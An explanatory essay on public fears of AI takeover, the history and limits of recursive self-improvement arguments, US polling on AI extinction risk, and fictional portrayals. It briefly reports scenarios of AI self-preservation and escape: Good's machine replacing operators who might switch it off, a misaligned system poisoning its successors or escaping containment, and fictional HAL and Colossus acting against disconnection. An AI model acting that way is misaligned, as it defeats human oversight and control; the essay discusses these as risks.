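# Public fears of AI takeover and expert views on the limits of self-improving AI

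## The ideas of AI takeover and self-improvement

An AI takeover is a situation in which artificial intelligence systems hold decisive power over what happens, against human wishes. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Many people who fear a takeover expect it to result from self-improvement, with machines improving themselves faster and faster until nobody can stop them. How reasonable that fear is depends partly on how fast self-improvement could go and what might slow it, and researchers disagree about both.

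The idea of AI takeover is older than the idea of self-improving AI. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) opens its timeline of such arguments with Butler. In Butler's essay, people rather than the machines themselves make the machines a little more capable each year, and people end up as the inferior race. A takeover therefore does not need runaway self-improvement. The mathematician John von Neumann in the 1940s and the statistician I. J. Good in the 1950s introduced the idea that machines might build better machines, and later writers nearly always present the two ideas together.

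### What counts as a takeover

AI takeover, human extinction, job loss and the misuse of AI by people can happen separately, but pollsters and headline writers often group them together.

A takeover could leave everyone alive. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) listed physical extinction as one possible result of superhuman machines and added that it might not be the scariest. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good imagined that machines took over and that people then became redundant and "ultimately extinct", but that sequence could stop after the takeover. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if a terrorist used an AI system to design a pathogen.

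Job loss is even less closely related to takeover. If machines did nearly all paid work while elected governments still made the rules, there would be mass unemployment but no takeover. The two are connected, though, because Vinge expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs as superhuman intelligence approached, and he called this a symptom. But a poll respondent who worries about her job does not necessarily expect machines to rule.

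In cases of misuse, people stay in charge of AI and use it to do harm. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a future in which humans still direct AI development and someone uses the results to watch whole populations. Writers treat these dangers as one partly because rapid self-improvement would worsen all of them. Transformer's article *When AI starts writing itself* lists job displacement, authoritarian misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend) as distinct worries, and argues that a burst of AI progress would leave less time to deal with any of them.

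The wording of survey questions matters because people can expect machines to take control without expecting the outcome to be bad. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered that question, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), recounts Michie's poll and reports their own survey from 2012 and 2013, which asked how likely human-level AI was to prove "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run. Someone who expected machines to rule kindly could report a substantial risk of takeover in Michie's poll and still choose "good" in the later survey.

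### Good's argument

The classic statement of how self-improvement would run away is a short passage by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
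4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to fault. If people can design the machine, and the machine is far better than people at design, then it ought to be able to improve on their work, and their work includes the machine itself. (This assumes that a better design exists, which seems a safe bet for the first model of anything.)

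The fourth step does not follow from the third, which does not establish how much better the new machine would be, how soon it could be designed or at what cost. Suppose that a machine with an ability of 100 on some scale designs one of 110, which designs one of 115, which designs one of 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as the third step requires, but the series never gets past 120. To conclude that an explosion would occur, Good needed a further premise, that each improvement makes the next one easier by more than the growing difficulty of the problem makes it harder. He did not argue for this premise here or in an earlier version from 1959, which lukeprog reproduces. In both versions he used an adverb to assert that an explosion would occur, and in 1959 the adverb was "clearly".

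Good came closest to giving an argument in a remark about cost. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. That is a guess about reaching the first ultraintelligent machine, but the explosion is supposed to start only after that machine exists.

Economists have since examined the missing premise. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and reply that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something it needs, such as computing power for experiments. Their reply does not refute Good, but it means that measurement is needed to settle whether his fourth step holds.

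Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He suggested valuing it at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His argument doesn't depend on that date, but the error is a reason for caution about forecasts in this field. By 1970 he had become warier about the condition that the machine be docile. In a passage quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that people who planned to switch off the power had overlooked that the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

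### From Good to Bostrom

Vinge focused on the loss of control. He complained that Good had described the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be anyone's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called the event the Singularity, described it as an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, hardware improvements would level off and the runaway would never start. Few people who quote Vinge mention this possibility, although it anticipates much of the later argument about limits.

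The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shifted attention to the goals an AI system would have. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among several reasons why AI might quickly pass the human level, along with extra hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. He concluded that designers must get an AI system's goals right, because they should assume that nobody could restrain it by force. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued more specifically that a system that becomes smarter also becomes better at rewriting itself, whereas people have improved their tools for thousands of years without redesigning the brain. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and possibly coining it. The economist Robin Hanson was an early opponent, and he titled one of his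 contributions to their 2008 debate "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger readership with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He predicted that a general acceleration of technology would lead to a singularity in 2045. He also expected people to merge with their machines, so his version involved less of a takeover than Vinge's.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by Müller and Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In practice the word now means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) argues that handing the future to machines is risky because they may not share human values. It adds that the handover could be sudden if AI improves itself recursively, or if a stock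 of computing power is already in place when the right software appears.

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction, and that Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Concern is no longer confined mainly to people outside the field. Transformer names the eminent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among those who have since warned that self-improving AI could threaten human existence.

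### What "recursive self-improvement" means

As the phrase spread, people began using it to mean different things. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found three uses. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the time AI needs to double in capability keeps shrinking. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement.

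People can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define it differently. According to the Anthropic essay, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, but people still chose which problems to work on. A reader who counts any feedback as recursive self-improvement would conclude that it has begun, while one who requires full autonomy would conclude that it has not. Favaro and Clark also say, "We are not there yet."

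Showing that AI is driving faster-than-exponential growth in its own abilities takes more than evidence of a speed-up. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. This is a real speed-up, but AI companies were also buying far more computing power over those years, so the figure does not show that AI caused it.

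Whitfill and Cunningham stopped using the term for technical purposes and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This is a better question because it separates whether AI works alone from whether progress accelerates, which the autonomy definition tends to blur. An AI system might do all the research alone and still make slower and slower progress, as in the series that stops short of 120, or progress might accelerate while people still do some of the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged from a rough calculation that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

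"Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous, though less so. Most writers mean that AI dramatically speeds up its own progress, compressing years of progress into months or less. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) meant a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. An economist who denies that an explosion is possible may be rejecting only this last possibility.

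### The public, commentators and experts

The public here means the general adult population that pollsters sample, most of whom have no professional tie to AI. Commentators are people who explain AI or argue about it for a general audience, such as journalists, authors, podcasters and politicians. Experts are people whose work bears directly on how AI develops or how fast it could develop. These groups overlap, since Vinge taught mathematics and wrote novels, and Clark co-founded an AI company and writes for the public.

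The word "expert" is the most ambiguous term, because at least four kinds of people claim it. Staff at AI laboratories see systems that nobody else has seen, but they have a career stake and often a financial stake in the answer. Even when they are candid, they can overestimate AI's effects. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median estimate of their own output was about four times what it would have been without AI. Favaro and Clark themselves expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Academic AI researchers have more independence and less access. Economists know how growth responds to its inputs but depend on the laboratories for data, and Cunningham and colleagues list figures they would like the companies to publish. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts, but mostly on questions that resolved within a few years.

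Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups of people, all of whom they called experts, and the answers differed by group.

| Group | Replies | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI (median) | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 90% | 24% |
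| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 50% | 8% |

People who had chosen to attend a conference on general AI put the probability of catastrophe at 24%, while the Greek researchers put it at 6%. The conference attendees were also much more likely to reply, so they supplied 72 of the 170 answers behind the headline average of 18%. A newspaper could have accurately reported either 6% or 24% as what "AI experts" believed. The figures are old and the samples small, so they are not a reliable guide to opinion in 2026.

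### What AI systems could do in late 2026

The technology these groups are arguing about is no longer wholly hypothetical. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. It also made a small AI training program run about 52 times faster, though the size of such a speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program run four times faster. AI agents had also run a research project in which they designed every experiment, though people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The models were weaker at judging what to do next in research. In sessions where a human had taken a wrong turn, a separate Claude model acting as judge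 rated Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the human's 64% of the time, but where the human's next move had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. These results date from May 2026 or earlier, and at the pace of recent years, they probably understate what AI will be able to do by the end of the year.

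## What polls show about public fear of AI

Polls about the dangers of AI measure at least four things: how worried people say they are, how likely they think a bad outcome is, how high they rank AI among their concerns (salience), and whether they support slowing or stopping AI development. The same public can appear very worried on one measure and largely unconcerned on another. In a 2026 poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI's threat to human survival. In another poll, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

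All of these polls sampled Americans, so they do not show what people in other countries fear.

### Worry

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Roser (2026) gives the wording in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

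This question is easy to say yes to. "Could potentially" is a double hedge, and a person can be very concerned about something she thinks has a 2% chance of happening, as most people would be about a 2% chance that their plane will crash. The question also doesn't specify a cause, so someone who pictures a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would give the same answer as someone who pictures machines taking power.

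In a separate Quinnipiac question, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The question made people choose, so the share of Americans who fear machines acting alone may be higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

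Polls that ask milder questions about AI find less alarm. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Roser reports that 52% said yes, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a survey that asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. In the June–July wave, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one, and 35% an equal mix. Neither question is about survival or control, so the results can't confirm Quinnipiac's 73%, but they do show general pessimism about AI.

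Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, can badly exaggerate support for extreme statements. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Polls on whether AI will destroy humanity may have the same problem, since that is also an extreme statement. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, but YouGov, the source of several of the best-known extinction figures, uses an opt-in panel.

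### Likelihood

Polls on how likely AI is to destroy humanity give different results because their answer options differ. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September poll for Politico in which about two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about a list of risks, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% called extinction likely. A year earlier, a Yahoo/YouGov poll had put that share at 53%, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025).

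| Poll | Dates | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov (Android Central) | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "Somewhat" or "very" likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico (Landymore) | September 2026 | More than 2,000 adults | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
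| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |

The three polls from 2026 are reasonably consistent. Someone might well call a 20% chance of extinction moderate but would not call it likely. On this reading, about two thirds of Americans think the danger is real, and roughly three in ten think it is high. In the Politico poll, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe humanity out, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. The Yahoo/YouGov figure is harder to reconcile, and the other answers in that poll suggest why.

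In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction from AI than of dangers closer to their own lives: hacking of secure computer systems (73%), the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater inequality (54%).

### Why so few people make it a priority

In a poll by The Argument, an American political magazine, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Of all voters polled, 25% considered extinction from AI likely but did not put AI in their top two.

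On these figures, 27 of every 100 voters call extinction from AI likely, and 25 of those 27 leave AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2 of the 27 who include it, compared with about 4 of the other 73. The rates are 7% and 5%, which are hard to tell apart after allowing for rounding. Voters who expect extinction therefore seem scarcely more likely than others to treat AI as a top issue, and most of the few voters who do treat it as one do not expect extinction.

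The format may partly explain this, since voters get only two choices and may use them on more immediate concerns, such as rent. But that would make believers and non-believers equally less likely to choose AI, and one would still expect believers to choose it more often.

Distance in time is a more plausible explanation. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument contend that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives. Voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI. This is decent evidence about jobs but weaker evidence about extinction, which would not affect one industry before the others. In a more direct 2023 YouGov poll, 51% of Americans thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within the next thousand years, but only 18%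 thought so of the next ten. Voters who expect extinction centuries from now can reasonably treat inflation as more urgent.

Many people do not think the technology itself is far off, however. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). If disaster ranks low because it seems distant, then many people must expect superhuman AI soon but disaster much later. That is possible, but it isn't the usual story of runaway self-improvement.

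Helplessness could have the same effect. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. If neither party seems better, the issue doesn't help a voter choose between them.

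Americans may doubt that politicians will act on AI, but most want them to. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Some people may also agree that extinction is likely because a pollster has suggested it and agreeing has no consequences for them. The 2023 YouGov poll provides a baseline, because it asked about AI alongside eight other ways for humanity to end. It found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 62% for an act of God, 36% for a global inability to have children and 25% for an alien invasion. Before the survey mentioned any cause, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% said they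 were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Worrying more about one cause of extinction than about extinction itself makes little sense, and YouGov concluded that merely mentioning a cause raises concern.

Many people also have no firm view unless a pollster asks for one. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered "don't know" as an answer to whether the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks, and 19% chose it. Only about 2% gave no answer to Quinnipiac's survival question.

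Still, people's opinions about AI are fairly stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves, four months apart. The correlation between their two answers on AI's impact on the country was 0.64 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), almost the same as the 0.66 for how often they used AI, a factual question. The calculation leaves out people who said they weren't sure, so it somewhat overstates how stable opinions are. The best explanation of The Argument's puzzle is probably that people have fairly settled, mostly bad feelings about AI and answer from those feelings when a pollster asks for the chance of extinction. Distance and distrust then make it easy to rank other things first.

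### Whether the answers are consistent

The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 shows how loosely people hold these beliefs. It asked how likely each of five statements was, and these shares called them somewhat or very likely:

- AI will keep improving but will never surpass human intelligence: 61%.
- AI will be able to perform any intellectual task that a human can: 64%.
- AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change: 60%.
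- AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it: 63%.
- AI will destroy humanity: 53%.

If everyone answered every item, at least 14% of respondents must have said both that AI would likely never surpass human intelligence and that it would likely destroy humanity, since 61% and 53% add up to 114%. By the same reasoning, at least 24% must have said both that AI would likely never surpass human intelligence and that it would likely become too intellectually advanced to control.

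The 14% are not necessarily confused. AI could destroy humanity without outsmarting it, for instance if someone used it to start a war or build a weapon, and Quinnipiac's later finding suggests that many people think of AI this way. The 24% are harder to defend. Machines no smarter than people could conceivably escape control because there are millions of them and they work fast, but a quarter of the public probably did not have this in mind when they heard the words "so intellectually advanced".

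A simpler explanation is that most people don't take "somewhat likely" to mean "more likely than not". If they take it to mean "could well happen", they can say it of two statements that can't both be true, as a football fan can of a win and a loss. Another possible explanation is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer puts forward. All five items drew between 53% and 64%, whether they were hopeful or frightening and whether or not they were compatible, as one would expect if many people were agreeing with everything.

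Pollsters can get around people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given by making them choose between statements. Gallup did this in June 2025, as reported in Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025). Some 49% called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", and 49% called it very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Threatening society is a far weaker claim than destroying humanity, yet it got less support than the 53% the stronger claim got four months later. That 53% should not count as evidence that most Americans had predicted the end of humanity.

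In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, the share of respondents who called loss of control likely was ten points higher than the share who called destruction likely, so at least a tenth of respondents could imagine people losing control of AI and surviving. Most polls cover only extinction and miss this group.

### Slowing down or stopping

Americans are much more consistent about the pace of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Other pollsters found similar shares saying "too fast" earlier in the year. The share was 59% in a January Fox News poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in a May YouGov poll (2026). Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose,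 while the answers in YouGov's poll add up to 100% without one. This may explain much of the gap between the two.

In September, Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four policies on the pace of AI development. It found that 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% chose the current pace and 5% chose going faster. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now so advanced that development should pause outright. This share is most likely higher than Quinnipiac's 30% because Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a milder option, which many people preferred. CBS News also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

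The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing. With no middle option, nearly a third did not know or did not answer. When the same people had to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. People want both, but most choose safety when they have to pick one. This helps explain why 77% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to stop or slow down AI development even though 69%, according to El Balad, thought it important to keep competing with China.

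The Future of Life Institute had an obvious interest in the result of its survey, which makes the survey a good test of how much a sponsor matters. It reported that 64% of adults wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or wanted it never to be built. The same share wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, and only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Without these, one person might think of a chatbot and another of an all-powerful machine. But the descriptions can also lead people to take the existence of superhuman AI for granted before they judge it.

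Much of the support in the institute's poll comes from the condition "until it is proven safe", because anyone who rejects it has to favour building something superhuman that nobody has shown to be safe. When Quinnipiac asked about stopping until safety could be evaluated and also offered a slowdown, support for stopping was less than half as high, even after another year of alarming news. But the 5% who chose maximum speed in the institute's poll match the 5% who chose going faster in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the matter, also got a far more lopsided result (86%) when it asked about safety standards. The institute's poll therefore seems to reflect a real and widespread wish for caution, which its wording turned into support for a conditional ban. Businesses also use wording that is hard to disagree with. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025)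 reports that 77% of adults in an Axios Harris survey wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time".

YouGov ran an experiment on question wording in April 2023, after an open letter from technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Support for a pause was 57% with the bare question, 61% when the question mentioned the letter and the fears it expressed, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But the poll had only 1,000 respondents, or about 330 for each version, so chance could create or hide a gap of several points. The experiment rules out a large effect from adding arguments for and against a pause. It does not test the effect of changing the options, which the 2026 polls suggest matters more.

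### How far fear has grown since 2023

The 27-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 46% in 2023 may be mostly due to wording, so it does not by itself show that fear of extinction has risen sharply. YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions in the survey had primed people, so YouGov reordered it, first gave people the chance to say that such an end was impossible, and surveyed 1,000 other people. The result was again 46%. Quinnipiac's phrase, "could potentially threaten human survival", is much weaker than YouGov's, and the two pollsters recruit people differently.

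The closest repeat of YouGov's 2023 question suggests the opposite. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. A later YouGov survey, which asked about "a technology" rather than AI, found 41%. Fear may well have risen sharply in the second half of 2026, but only a poll that repeats the 2023 wording would show by how much.

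Majorities already saw AI as a danger to humanity in 2023. Business Insider reported that year that 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as an existential threat. Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) reports that the poll surveyed 4,415 adults, of whom 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided. More than three years later, the Politico poll found about two thirds. Quinnipiac asked a different question in 2023, whether AI would threaten or help humanity. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports that 54% said "threaten" and 31% said "help".

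Pollsters have repeated broader questions, and these do show a change. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026, an increase that Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) also reports. In September 2026 it was 53%. A similar question from Gallup (2026) got 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so on that measure Americans have only returned to where they were. Pew's question has the longest record. According to Roser, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered the opposite group by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. (Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021.)

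Most of the recent rise in Quinnipiac's figure came before the AI incidents of summer 2026, and the figure hardly changed between the polls before and after them. Annenberg also did most of its second wave before the incidents became public, and it found no significant change since the spring in the share who expected AI to be bad for the country. However, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in those four months. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the September poll has a margin of error of three points.

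### Age, use of AI and party

Young adults are the most worried about extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 60% of those under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Much of this gap is not specific to AI, since 62% of the younger group and 29% of the older group were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. Young adults are also more pessimistic about AI in general. In Annenberg's June–July wave, 47% of adults under 30 and 30% of those 65 and over expected AI to have a negative impact on the country.

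Young Americans have become more concerned about AI in recent years, and McClain and Park (2026) link this to jobs in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. According to Pew figures reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026), the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 63% in 2024 to 73%. Rising concern among young people is therefore poor evidence that more of them fear an AI takeover.

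Polls differ on whether younger or older adults are more comfortable with the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC survey, 70% of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, 28% of adults under 45 said the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

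In 2023, 63% of people who used AI fairly frequently were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. By summer 2026 the pattern was reversed on Annenberg's broader question, with 29% of heavy users expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. The surveys asked different questions, and the groups being compared had also changed. Frequent users in 2023 were early adopters. By the time of the Annenberg survey, four fifths of adults had used AI in the past month, and the people who still avoided it may have done so because they disliked it.

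The party gap has reversed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw a risk to civilisation. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The questions differed, so the matching figures are a coincidence, but other polls from 2026 also show more concern among Democrats. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", which may have influenced his supporters.

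## How fiction, commentators and the news portray self-improving AI

In the popular picture of an AI takeover, a single machine suddenly becomes conscious, rewrites its own code overnight and turns on the people who built it. Most researchers who worry about self-improving AI have a different process in mind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes large numbers of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) doing research and development on an AI company's computers, where they write code, run experiments and help build their successors.

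### The popular picture in fiction

Hostility to humans is the oldest part of how fiction portrays self-improving AI. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", a factory makes artificial workers out of living matter, and the workers rise up and kill everyone except one builder. The robots never improve themselves. A company scientist alters them, and another character burns the only copy of the formula for making them. Unable to make more of their kind, the robots beg the builder to work out how.

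*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, offers an explanation of why such stories keep coming back. Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will extend their lives but fear losing their humanity. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming obsolete, and they hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear losing interest in one another. Stories like *R.U.R.* draw on a hope for dominance, through machines that work or fight for their owners, and the fear that those machines will rise up. Runaway self-improvement is not among these hopes and fears.

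In Harlan Ellison's 1967 story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, a computer hates people so much that it keeps five of them alive for over a century to torture them. Researchers don't expect anything like this, because a machine would have to care a great deal about people to hate them that much. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people but have another use for their atoms. A misaligned system wouldn't need ill will to do what Chan and colleagues worry about, which is to "poison" the development of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it.

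The single machine became standard in fiction in the 1960s, when a computer filled a room. I. J. Good, who had just published his argument for an intelligence explosion, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The film's computer, HAL, kills most of its crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it, but it never makes itself more intelligent. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, but the story doesn't develop the idea further.

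*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is closer to what researchers fear. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons, and the computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two exchange mathematics that soon goes beyond anything people know. When their makers cut the connection, Colossus launches a missile to force them to restore it. It ends up ruling the world, with most people still alive, and promises peace, which is roughly the goal its designers gave it.

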